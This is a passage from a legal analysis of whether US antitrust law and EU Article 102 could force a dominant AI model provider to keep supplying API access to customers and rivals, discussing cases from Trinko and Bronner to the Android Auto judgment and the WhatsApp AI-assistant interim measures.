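Scalia wrote that the Court had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or reject it, so the doctrine survives in some lower courts without the Supreme Court's approval. He added that it would not help the plaintiff, because it applies only when access is unavailable and the 1996 Act already provided access. That reasoning would not defeat an AI case, because no federal agency has a comparable power to make an AI provider serve its rivals.

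*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) removed another argument, the price squeeze, in which a company that sells both an input and a finished product raises the price of the input and cuts the price of the product, leaving its rivals no profit. AT&T's rivals accused it of doing this with high-speed internet service. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a firm with no duty to supply its rivals also has no duty to charge them a price that lets them compete.

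Suppose the coding-tool firm pays the provider $18 a month for each user and spends another $5 on everything else, while the provider sells its own coding tool for $20. If the firm matches that price, it loses $3 a month on every user. Under *linkLine*, the firm has no claim unless the provider has a separate duty to supply it or the $20 price is predatory. A predatory price is normally one that is below the provider's own cost and that the provider can later raise to recover its losses.

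Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) emphasises that the Court refused to combine two failing claims, one about wholesale supply and one about retail prices, into a successful one. But in 2024 the Fourth Circuit revived a rival power company's suit against Duke Energy because the trial judge had examined each of Duke's tactics in isolation. A customer that suffers a price squeeze, slower service and a sudden cut-off would rely on the Fourth Circuit's decision to argue that they should be considered together.

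Lower courts have also made the motive requirement in *Aspen Skiing* harder to meet. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had let outside developers use certain features of Windows 95 before its release and then withdrew them, which hurt Novell's word processor, WordPerfect. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch accepted that the companies had dealt with each other voluntarily, but he ruled for Microsoft because the evidence suggested that it had withdrawn the features to increase the profits of its own office software.

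That reasoning would protect many AI providers. Suppose the coding-tool firm's business brings the provider $6 million a year in profit. If the provider expects to earn $8 million a year from users who switch to its own coding tool, cutting the firm off raises its profit right away. If it expects only $2 million, because most users will choose someone else's tool, it is giving up $4 million a year, and the firm can question its reason for doing so. The firm would need the provider's internal forecasts to tell these cases apart.

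### Qualcomm's refusal to license rivals

The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to technology licences in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Qualcomm makes modem chips and owns patents on technology that phones need to connect to mobile networks. It licensed the patents to phone makers but refused to license rival chipmakers. A trial judge found that the refusal broke antitrust law and ordered Qualcomm to license them. On appeal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conceded that the judge was wrong to find a duty to deal under *Aspen Skiing*, but defended the result on other grounds.

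The Ninth Circuit reversed the order. Qualcomm had licensed some chipmakers in the past, but it earned more by licensing phone makers, and patent exhaustion could have prevented it from charging at both levels. Its change of policy therefore sacrificed no short-term profit. Qualcomm also applied the policy to every rival chipmaker. It had promised standards organisations that it would license on fair terms, but the court thought contract or patent law was the better way to deal with any breach.

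The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, the home state of the three largest providers. But an excluded AI customer could argue that its case is different. Qualcomm did not generally try to stop rival chipmakers from using its patented technology, so they could still make and sell their chips. An application company without API access can't use the provider's model at all.

### The four elements applied to a frontier model

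The result of the *MCI* test depends heavily on how far ahead the provider is. In today's market, three large providers sell models that can support most of the same applications. In the hypothetical market, a single provider earns 80% of enterprise revenue, and its model reliably finishes a week's programming work, while the next best model finishes only an afternoon's.

The requirement of control by a monopolist isn't met today. To meet it, a plaintiff would need evidence that one provider had kept a dominant share for a sustained period, or had raised prices without losing many customers. In the hypothetical market, the plaintiff could point to the provider's dominant share and use purchasing records to show that customers didn't regard weaker models as substitutes. The provider would reply that its lead was temporary.

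The claim fails even more clearly today on the requirement that competitors be unable to duplicate the facility. Other companies have already built comparable models, and an application company can buy access from them. According to Taladay, the Ninth Circuit treats a facility as essential only if controlling it gives its owner the power to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it. A model that makes a product somewhat better does not meet that standard. To change this conclusion, the coding-tool firm would need tests showing that its assistant could not be sold with any other available model.

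In the hypothetical market, the firm could probably make that case. It might not have to prove that nobody could ever train such a model. The Justice Department cites a 1986 decision in which the Seventh Circuit found that a basketball arena was essential because building another would have cost an unreasonable amount for the business at stake. Spending billions of dollars on a frontier model to sell a coding assistant might seem just as unreasonable. But if competitors usually caught up within a year, a judge might see little point in a duty to supply that could take several years of litigation to impose.

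Denial of access would be easier to prove if the provider had stopped supplying the rival completely, as OpenAI did with Cursor, than if it kept serving the rival but gave its own coding tool faster responses or earlier access to new features. Besanson and Celani expect this second form of exclusion to be more common in AI than outright refusal, and propose detecting it by repeatedly measuring delays and error rates. Under *Trinko*, courts treat slow or poor service to a rival as a kind of refusal, so the rival would still have to prove a duty to supply.

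Providing access to the coding-tool firm is feasible, since the provider was already doing it at a published price. If the provider had run short of computing power, it could argue that serving the firm would mean turning other customers away. The firm could answer with evidence that the provider was still accepting new customers of similar size.

The new laboratory would find it much harder to win, even in the hypothetical market. AT&T had to connect MCI's long-distance network to its local lines, but it did not have to help MCI build a second local network. The laboratory wants help building another version of the facility itself. If a court allows the provider to refuse for a legitimate business reason, protecting its research from a direct competitor would be a strong one. The laboratory would then need evidence that this reason was a pretext, for example that the provider knowingly sold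 the same help to other model developers and refused only the one it feared.

The legal-software firm fails the duplication requirement in both markets because a weaker model or a few paralegals could supply the labels it needs for old contracts. A provider can be far ahead in difficult work without controlling anything essential to this firm.

### Refusal and conditional dealing

The cases so far mostly concern a supplier that will not serve a rival, or will do so only at a price the rival cannot accept. Courts are less protective of a supplier that sells to customers on the condition that they stay away from its competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice made the same distinction in *Competition and Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in May 2009 after a change of administration. The Department was very sceptical of duties to deal, but said that conditional refusals raise different concerns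 and that courts should examine the effects of the condition.

The starting point is *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). The *Journal*, a newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, reached almost every family in town. When a radio station opened nearby, the newspaper refused to sell local advertising to businesses that also advertised on the station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. The newspaper's condition threatened to take away the station's local advertisers. If the newspaper had only refused to carry the station's own advertisements, the station could still have sold airtime to every shop in Lorain.

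A dominant AI provider would come close to these facts if it let business customers use its model only on the condition that they bought nothing from Google. The plaintiff would also have to show that the condition closed off a substantial part of the market, often around 40% or 50% in exclusive-contract cases. If the affected customers made up only 10% of enterprise spending, Google could still compete for the other 90%.

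Requiring a customer to stop training its own model, even with tools bought elsewhere, would also look suspicious, because the provider would be using its control over one product to stop independent work on another. Cursor and Harvey have begun to train models, so they are potential competitors of their suppliers as well as customers.

The competing-use clauses described earlier are narrower, because they leave customers free to build a rival with another provider's model. A court could see such a clause as an advance announcement that the provider will not help competitors. The closest precedent involves Facebook's former rules for app developers.

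### Facebook's rule against copying its core functions

Facebook Platform was a set of APIs that connected other apps to the social network. One API, Find Friends, let people who joined a new app see which of their Facebook friends already used it. Facebook at first welcomed competing apps, but from 2011 it limited what outside developers could do with Platform. In 2013 it told them not to use Platform to promote, or export user data to, any product that "replicates a core Facebook product or service without our permission". It dropped this rule in December 2018.

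Facebook's rule strongly resembles an AI provider's terms. Facebook controlled a valuable technical service, encouraged developers to depend on it, and then excluded those that competed with its own products. Like Anthropic's clause, the rule allowed exceptions with the company's approval. According to the states, apps suddenly had broken or faulty features when they lost access.

The FTC and 46 states, joined by the District of Columbia and Guam, sued Facebook separately in December 2020. Both complaints also challenged its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the states' case. He also dismissed the FTC's complaint, partly because it gave too little support for its claim that Facebook held over 60% of the market, but he allowed the agency to file an amended complaint.

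Boasberg held that Facebook could lawfully use its platform rules to refuse rivals it had never dealt with. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* sets out the test Boasberg drew from *Aspen Skiing* and later cases. For a refusal to be unlawful, the monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing with the rival, it must already sell the product to similar customers, and its refusal must suggest that it was giving up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. Under Boasberg's strict reading of the last requirement, harming competition had to be the only conceivable reason for giving up that profit. Facebook had cut off some apps it had previously served, but those refusals were several years old and could not support the injunction the FTC wanted.

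On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), treating the rule against copying core functions as a refusal to help competitors under *Trinko*. The federal government, supporting the states, argued that the policy did more than an ordinary refusal, but the judges saw the same effect: rivals lost valuable access and became weaker. They also noted that the states had identified only seven banned apps, although more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to Facebook by May 2013.

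The states also challenged a 2011 rule that forbade apps running inside Facebook to link to or promote apps on competing social platforms. They compared the rule to the conduct in *Lorain Journal*, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because developers remained free to make other apps for Facebook's competitors. The states also hadn't shown how many developers the rule discouraged or how much the competitors needed those developers.

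The case helps AI providers, but it leaves the coding-tool firm with several arguments. App developers paid nothing for Facebook Platform, while the firm pays for every request, which makes it easier to show that the relationship was profitable. The firm could also sue promptly and ask for damages, which would avoid the problem of seeking an injunction against an abandoned policy. Its product would stop working without a model, whereas many apps could run without Find Friends. The firm would still have to prove that the provider had monopoly power and sacrificed profit.

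Slawson uses an example about computing power to show how difficult it can be to prove sacrifice. A dominant cloud company would probably lose if it stopped supplying every AI developer except its own partner and left profitable capacity unused, but it would win if it used that capacity to improve its own model substantially. Even a tiny improvement might be enough under Boasberg's strict test, because the company could cite it as a conceivable reason for cutting off supply. An AI provider could make the same argument if it moved capacity from the coding-tool firm to its own coding tool.

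The FTC filed a new complaint, and in January 2022 Boasberg let its claims about Instagram and WhatsApp proceed, but not the ones about platform rules. After a trial, he ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, on November 18, 2025. The FTC had defined a market for personal social networking that left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people used them as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram, so Meta did not currently have a monopoly, whether or not it had one years earlier. He did not need to decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition, and he added nothing new about API access.

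The FTC had to prove a current monopoly almost five years after it filed its case, and the apps people used had changed by then. A lawsuit against a leading AI provider could fail for the same reason if a competitor caught up before trial. This risk would be smaller for a customer seeking damages for a past cut-off, because the customer could ask the court to examine the market at the time of the refusal.

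### The argument over reviving the doctrine

The main objection to forced sharing is that it may discourage investment. A company may not spend billions of dollars on a new model if a court can later make it share the benefits, and its rivals may wait to use that model instead of building their own. Taladay adds that the essential facilities doctrine interferes with property rights and is too unstable to govern digital markets. The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda called it "less a doctrine than an epithet", because it labels a facility essential without a test for when its owner should have to share it.

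Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, objects that the essential facilities doctrine draws attention away from whether the company did anything anticompetitive. Nachbar would keep it as a possible remedy after a court has found a violation on other grounds.

Nikolas Guggenberger, who also wrote for the Competition Policy International collection, wants to revive the doctrine and thinks many of the objections to it rest on myths. One is that a monopolist has no reason to monopolise a neighbouring market. According to this argument, a provider with the only adequate model can collect all the available profit through its API price, so it gains nothing by driving out the coding-tool firm. But the provider might exclude the firm to protect its original monopoly, because the firm could otherwise gain users and data that would help it build a rival model.

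Other critics of the present law would change the test without relying on essential facilities. In the same collection, Erik Hovenkamp argues that platforms' refusals often resemble tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to gain sales of another. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, the Justice Department official complained that people quote *Trinko*'s statement of the right to choose customers without its opening words, "as a general matter". He also objected to courts that always require a previous course of dealing, and criticised the 2021 dismissal of the states' case against Facebook.

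Another, more direct reply to the investment objection is that the price of access can protect the owner's return. At hearings that the Justice Department summarised in 2008, the economist Steven Salop proposed a price that would compensate a monopolist for the profit it lost when customers moved to the rival. Suppose it costs the provider $10 a month to run its model for one of the coding-tool firm's users, and the provider earns $8 a month in profit on each user of its own tool. If half the firm's users would otherwise have bought the provider's tool, the provider loses an average of $4 a month in profit for each user the firm serves. Charging the firm $14 a month per user would therefore leave the provider no worse off.

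At that price, the duty to supply would not reduce the provider's reward for developing the model. The coding-tool firm could still succeed if it had a better product or lower costs. But a judge would have to estimate how many users would switch, and revise that estimate whenever the model or either tool changed. Some participants in the hearings thought judges could often use existing market prices as a guide. A provider's published API rates would be a starting point. Setting a price for the new laboratory would be much harder, because the provider could lose sales across its whole business by helping it.

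A duty that depends on past dealing can also discourage companies from dealing in the first place. The Justice Department gave this as a reason to give little weight to the end of an existing relationship. A provider that feared such a duty could keep its best model out of the API from the start and offer it only inside its own products. Under *Trinko*, a rival that never had access would then have a weaker claim than a customer the provider had served for years.

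## When EU competition law makes a dominant firm supply its rivals

A customer cut off by an AI provider would have a better chance of regaining access in the EU than in the United States. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, and European courts have several times treated a refusal to supply a rival as an abuse. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made such a refusal easier to challenge when the firm built its platform for other companies to use. If that ruling covers model APIs, premise 2 (that no law requires the provider to supply the customer anyway) would be false for some customers of a provider that became dominant in Europe.

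### Dominance and abuse under Article 102

Like American law, Article 102 lets a company become dominant by selling a better product, but it is stricter about what the company does afterwards. In *Michelin* (1983), the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. The article's examples of abuse include imposing unfair trading conditions and limiting technical development in ways that harm consumers.

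A firm can also be dominant under European law at a lower market share than an American monopoly claim requires. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, explain how the Commission will enforce EU competition law against conduct that excludes competitors. Under the guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% share but still possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). Anthropic had an estimated 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, which was too little for an American monopoly claim but enough to raise the question of dominance in Europe. A regulator would still have to measure European sales and explain why OpenAI and Google did not restrain Anthropic.

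Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more" firms, so several companies can be dominant together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held about 88% of the enterprise market and have similar bans on using their models to compete with them. But to establish joint dominance, the European Commission would have to show that they behaved as a single entity in the market, which is hard to reconcile with their competition on price and performance.

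A customer in Europe doesn't have to prove that the supplier gave up short-term profit, a requirement that defeats many American claims. The customer can also complain of a price squeeze. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a squeeze can be an abuse even when the dominant firm had no duty to supply, contrary to the American rule in *linkLine*. In the earlier example, the provider charged the coding-tool firm $18 a month per user and sold its own tool for $20. The usual test is whether the provider could sell its tool without making a loss if it also had to pay $18 for the model. If its other costs were $5, it would lose $3 a month on each user, and the squeeze would probably be unlawful if it could drive out competitors.

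Europe is also strict about conditions that stop customers from buying from competitors. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes how the Commission retreated from parts of a draft that would have presumed several practices harmful. But exclusive dealing is still presumed harmful, Crowell & Moring report, so a dominant provider that made customers promise to buy nothing from Google would have to show that the promise did no harm.

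### From television listings to Windows servers

One of the first European cases on refusal to supply resembles the coding-tool firm's situation. Commercial Solvents, an American company, controlled the supply of a chemical used to make a tuberculosis drug. It decided to make the drug itself and refused to keep supplying its customer Zoja, an Italian drug maker. In 1974 the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier of a raw material may not cut off such a customer in order to eliminate it as a competitor, even if the supplier wants to enter the customer's market.

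Later cases concerned companies that had never supplied the rival or that owned intellectual property in what the rival wanted. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters serving Ireland and Northern Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes, but no guide covered all the channels. When the publisher Magill produced a combined guide, the broadcasters used their copyright in the listings to stop it. The Court of Justice accepted that refusing a copyright licence is not normally an abuse, but it found exceptional circumstances. The broadcasters were the only source of the listings, their refusal prevented a new product that viewers wanted, and they had no justification for keeping the market in weekly guides to themselves.

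*Bronner* (1998) showed how hard it can be to prove that an input is indispensable. Mediaprint, whose newspapers had almost half of Austria's daily circulation, ran the country's only nationwide early-morning home-delivery service. Oscar Bronner, the publisher of *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of circulation, offered to pay to use the service. The Court of Justice held that Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks instead, even if these worked less well. It was also not enough that his paper was too small to support its own delivery service. He had to show that a second service would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

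That rule is hard for an AI customer to meet. Suppose a frontier model costs $5 billion to develop and the coding-tool firm earns $200 million a year. The firm couldn't afford to build its own model, but the test in *Bronner* is whether a company with as many customers as the provider could do so profitably. Several companies already develop frontier models, which suggests that it could. An American court might be more sympathetic on this point if it followed the basketball arena decision, where the court compared the cost of a new arena with the business at stake.

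In *IMS Health* (2004), a competitor struggled to win customers because they were used to the dominant firm's format. IMS sold reports on medicine sales in Germany, divided into 1,860 areas called "bricks". Drug companies had helped design this map and had organised their sales data around it. The competitor, NDC, tried to sell reports using a different map, but potential customers were reluctant to switch, so NDC adopted one very close to IMS's. IMS then sued for copyright infringement. The Court of Justice told the German court to decide whether the map was indispensable by considering the customers' part in creating it and the cost of changing to another. It also held that NDC had to intend to offer new products, not merely duplicate what IMS already sold.

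The ruling makes switching costs relevant to AI. If a law firm's staff and software have adapted to one model over several years, a rival supplier may be unable to win the business even if its model scores as well on tests. Today's API customers would struggle to argue this, because many coding tools already let users choose between models.

In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's second-highest court relaxed the conditions. Microsoft had over 90% of the market for personal computer operating systems. Sun Microsystems and other companies sold operating systems for the office servers that store files and manage printers, and they needed technical information to make these systems work smoothly with Windows. Microsoft refused to disclose all of it. The European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to provide the information, and the court upheld the decision.

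That court held that the Commission could act on a risk that effective competition would be eliminated, even if a few rivals survived in niches. It also accepted that a refusal can harm consumers by limiting technical development, even without proof that the refusal blocked a particular new product. Microsoft argued that disclosure would reduce its incentive to innovate, but the court found no convincing evidence of this. It noted that the order covered specifications and not source code, so competitors could make their products compatible with Windows but could not clone it.

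The conditions for a duty to supply that emerged from these cases are:

1. **Indispensability.** The rival cannot carry on its business without the input, and there is no actual or potential substitute.
2. **Elimination of effective competition.** The refusal is likely to remove effective competition in the market where the rival wants to use the input.
3. **A new product, where intellectual property is involved.** The refusal prevents a product that consumers want or, after *Microsoft*, limits technical development.
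4. **No objective justification.** The dominant firm has no good reason to refuse.

The second condition is slightly unsettled. The Court of Justice still uses *Bronner*'s stricter wording, which requires that the refusal be likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access.

### The Android Auto judgment

Google's Android Auto lets drivers use some of their phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 Enel X, which belongs to a group that manages over 60% of Italy's public charging stations for electric cars, asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, its app for finding and booking a charger. Google refused, at first saying that the only compatible apps from other companies were media and messaging apps. It later cited safety and the resources needed to build a new template, the software framework that each category of app uses to work with Android Auto.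 Google Maps worked on Android Auto and could also direct drivers to chargers.

Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued on appeal that JuicePass did not need Android Auto. Drivers were using JuicePass more and more, along with competing apps that were not on Android Auto either. Under *Bronner*, that would have been a good defence.

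But the *Bronner* condition of indispensability does not apply when a firm developed a platform for third parties as well as for itself. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), an official summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if access would only make the other company's app more attractive to consumers.

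The full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), bases this distinction on incentives to invest. If competitors could easily demand access to a facility that a firm built for itself, the firm and its competitors would both have less reason to build one. That concern is weaker when the firm always meant other companies to use the facility, because admitting one more does not fundamentally change the firm's business model. A court can tell that a platform is meant for others if the firm has already given some of them access.

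A refusal still has to harm competition. The authority must show that the refusal could exclude a competing product or hinder or delay its development, and that the dominant firm was not simply competing on the merits. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted continued growth by the company that was refused supply as evidence in the dominant firm's favour, although such growth does not prove that the refusal was harmless.

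A dominant firm may refuse to open its platform to another company if doing so is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it must build what the other company needs within a reasonable time. It may charge for this, at a price that should take account of the development cost and the firm's right to a benefit. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision* reports that Italy's highest administrative court substantially upheld the decision against Google in October 2025.

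An earlier group of cases reaches a similar result for customers that already have access. Paul, Weiss' *ECJ Hands Down Landmark Decision on Access Restriction Abuses* traces these cases to a 2021 judgment against Slovak Telekom. If a dominant firm already supplies a company but on unfair conditions, the regulator doesn't have to make the firm take on a new customer, so *Bronner* does not apply. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026) notes that the Commission's 2026 guidelines preserve this difference by listing restrictions on access separately from refusals to supply.

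### Whether a model API is built for others

On a straightforward reading, *Android Auto* covers a commercial model API. A provider publishes prices, writes instructions for outside developers and lets almost anyone open an account. It expects customers' fees to help pay for the model, so supplying one more application company is part of its planned business. The coding-tool firm's case looks stronger than Enel's, since the provider can supply the firm without building anything new, while Google had to build a new template for Enel.

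The provider could reply that it developed the model for itself, uses it in its own chatbot, coding tool and research, and opened only the API. This reply seems weak, because *Bronner* protects infrastructure that a firm developed *solely* for its own needs, and few providers could say that of a model they were already selling. The reply would be much more persuasive for a model the provider had never offered to outsiders.

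A better argument is that a model is not a platform in the relevant sense. Android Auto connects drivers with apps, and once a template exists, adding another app costs Google little. An API customer buys computing power with every request, and if the provider is short of it, serving one customer makes others wait. This is closer to selling electricity than to admitting an app. However, the judgment refers to "infrastructure" in general terms, and its reasoning about investment doesn't depend on how much each use costs. Running costs and scarce capacity probably matter more to the price a provider may charge and its justification for refusing supply than to whether the ruling applies.

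A provider might also argue that it opened its API only for some uses and never designed it for rival model developers, whom its terms have always excluded. Google similarly told Enel that Android Auto was open to media and messaging apps, but it did not escape liability. If a dominant firm could avoid the ruling by excluding competitors from the start, the ruling would protect very few of them.

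Even so, a rival model maker is in a different position from an app developer. Enel wanted its app on Android Auto, not Google's help in building a competing system for cars. The new laboratory would use the provider's model to build a replacement for that model, so supplying the laboratory could undermine the sales that were meant to pay for the investment. Having to supply it would change the provider's business model, and a court could reasonably apply *Bronner* to the laboratory while applying *Android Auto* to the coding-tool firm.

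The laboratory can fairly reply that it wants the same service as other customers at the same price, and that it intends to build a competing facility, which is what *Bronner* was supposed to encourage. The Court of Justice of the European Union also repeated that an abuse can harm competition in the dominant firm's own market as well as in a neighbouring one, but no judgment has settled the point. A laboratory that used the model to find bugs would have a better case than one that distilled it, because the fact that rivals could not clone Windows was a reason for ordering disclosure in *Microsoft*.

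### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The European Commission has already applied these ideas to an AI market, in a case about access to Meta's messaging service WhatsApp. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and several companies used it to offer AI assistants to WhatsApp users. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from the API when AI was the main service they offered, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025). A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about its orders. According to Verdict, the rule applied to new AI providers from October 15, 2025, and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available on WhatsApp.

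The developer of the assistant Poke.com, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor complained, GDN Online reports. The case then moved quickly by the standards of competition law:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation covering the European Economic Area except Italy, whose own authority orders interim measures the same month |
| February 9, 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its objections and announces that it intends to impose interim measures |
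| March 4, 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants but charges them a fee |
| April 15, 2026 | The Commission sends further objections and adds Italy to its case |
| June 9, 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |
| October 20, 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision |

Interim measures are temporary orders that the Commission can make before it finishes an investigation. To make one, it must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, it had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

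According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It also appeared to have abused that position by closing infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", a description that closely follows *Android Auto*. The Commission thought the fee amounted in practice to another ban. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told reporters that competitors could not sustain the fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

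Meta objects that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for. It also argued that rival assistants did not need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems, but MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected both arguments. If Meta disobeys the order, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

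The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law, and no ruling on the appeal has been reported. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* points to a discouraging precedent for the Commission. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, but a court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew them.

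Steptoe also expects the final decision to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. Requiring indispensability seems too demanding after *Android Auto*, since Meta had opened the API to outside businesses. But if the General Court decides that *Android Auto* does not cover a platform like WhatsApp, the Commission may have to meet the *Bronner* test. The answer will matter to AI providers because their APIs are similarly open to outside businesses.

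Meta controls a way of reaching users here, not a model. It is dominant because people use the messaging app their friends use, which makes the app hard to leave. A business can switch models without persuading anyone else to switch, so the same evidence would not prove that an AI provider was dominant. Restoring free access to a messaging API also costs less than supplying a frontier model for free, and an order against an AI provider would more likely require the old prices than free supply.

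The terms themselves are more comparable. Meta distinguished businesses that used AI to support another service from those that offered their own assistant, and a competing-use clause makes the same kind of distinction. The Commission treated Meta's restriction as an apparent refusal to supply rather than a permissible limit on what the API was for. It also considered whether competitors could afford the access Meta formally offered. A dominant AI provider that replaced a ban with a very high price for rivals could expect the same treatment.

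The order came nearly eight months after Meta changed its terms. That is long enough for a start-up to fail, but much shorter than the almost five years that the Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook took to reach judgment.

### Whether a model could become an essential facility

In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (August 2024), Zapata Sevilla argued that the most capable general-purpose models could become essential to companies that build on them. Training such a model takes data, computing power and expertise that few companies have, and the developer can spread the cost over very many uses. More users may also attract more developers and bring in more data, which help improve the model. If these effects became strong enough, the market could "tip", with one closed model becoming the standard that other businesses have to use.

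The argument applies only where customers have no viable alternative. Zapata Sevilla expects problems mainly with models that are both general-purpose and at the frontier, because more companies can afford to build smaller or specialised ones. Good open-weight models would also reduce customers' dependence.

The article favours a strict test for mandatory access, even in a market that has tipped. It builds on the competition law professor Nicolas Petit's view that large technology companies often hold a monopoly in one market while competing hard to open new ones. AI has given them a way to attack each other's established businesses, as when Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to its Bing search engine to challenge Google. A duty to share models could discourage investment in such challenges. The article appeared six months before *Android Auto*, which made the test less strict for platforms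 open to outsiders.

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) doubt that the market will tip. They found many different models, heavy investment and barriers to entry that were falling, partly because developers could build on open-weight models instead of starting from nothing. The think tank that published the paper received support from Amazon and Microsoft, which sell computing power to AI developers, but Meyers and Bourreau also identify risks, including smaller developers' growing dependence on large models and large companies' control over users' histories. Users may find it hard to replace a chatbot that holds three years of their work history, even when another model is just as capable.

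The two accounts differ mainly in their forecasts. In both, the case for compulsory access depends on whether customers have good alternatives. A regulator would learn little about this from the number of models on sale, and more from what customers did when a supplier raised its price or withdrew a model, and from how long competitors took to match each new release.

### The Digital Markets Act and the UK regime

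The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes fixed duties on large digital companies designated as "gatekeepers", without requiring proof of an abuse. These duties apply only to services in listed categories, such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and general-purpose AI models are not a listed category. A chatbot might qualify as a search engine or virtual assistant, but the resulting duties would apply to that service and would not automatically require the provider to open the API behind it. The Act's duty to give businesses fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks.

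The Digital Markets Act may not cover a dispute about AI even when the firm is a designated gatekeeper. Meta is a gatekeeper, yet the Commission relied on Article 102 in the WhatsApp case. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's duties applied, because its duty to open messaging services benefits rival messaging companies and not AI assistants. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, but Zapata Sevilla notes that it requires providers to give information to companies that build on their models, which does not amount to a right of access.

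The United Kingdom's regime is more flexible. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a large company for any digital activity in which it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The authority can then write rules for that company, including rules on fair terms. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. The search designation includes Google's AI-generated search answers but not its Gemini assistant, and none of the designations covers selling access to a model. The authority could designate a model provider for that activity after a further investigation. Britain's ordinary ban on abuse of dominance closely resembles Article 102, but British courts do not have to follow *Android Auto*, which the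 Court of Justice decided after Britain left the EU.

### The three test customers in the EU

None of the three customers has a strong claim today, because no provider is clearly dominant. Suppose instead that one provider earns 80% of European enterprise revenue and its model is far ahead of the rest, as in the hypothetical market used for American law.

The coding-tool firm would then have a strong case. If the provider closed the firm's account to favour its own coding tool, the firm could rely on *Commercial Solvents* as an established customer and on *Android Auto* as the user of a service built for outsiders. It would need evidence that losing the model could hinder competition among coding tools, such as tests showing that its product became much worse with the next best model. In America the claim might fail because the provider expected extra profit from its own tool, but in Europe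 that profit would not justify the refusal. The provider would need a reason such as a real shortage of computing power or a security risk that it could not manage in a less restrictive way.

The provider could still charge the firm a price that covered the provider's costs and gave it a suitable return, but not one so high that it excluded an efficient competitor. The firm might also challenge the competing-use clause while its account was still open, arguing that the clause was an unfair condition on access it already had. Because the firm could run out of money waiting for a final decision, it would probably ask the Commission, a national authority or a national court for a temporary order.

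Whether the new laboratory would win depends on which test the court applies. Under *Bronner*, it would have to show that nobody could develop a competitive model without the provider's help. It would probably fail, because its engineers could write and debug their own training code with help from weaker models. It might succeed if the provider's model did research so much faster than people that no laboratory could keep up without it. Under *Android Auto*, the laboratory would only have to show that the refusal could hinder competition between models, which is much easier when a dominant provider denies its rivals the best research tool available. The provider would argue that it is entitled to protect its investment from a direct competitor. The court might accept that argument for a ban on distillation but be more sceptical of it for a ban on fixing bugs.

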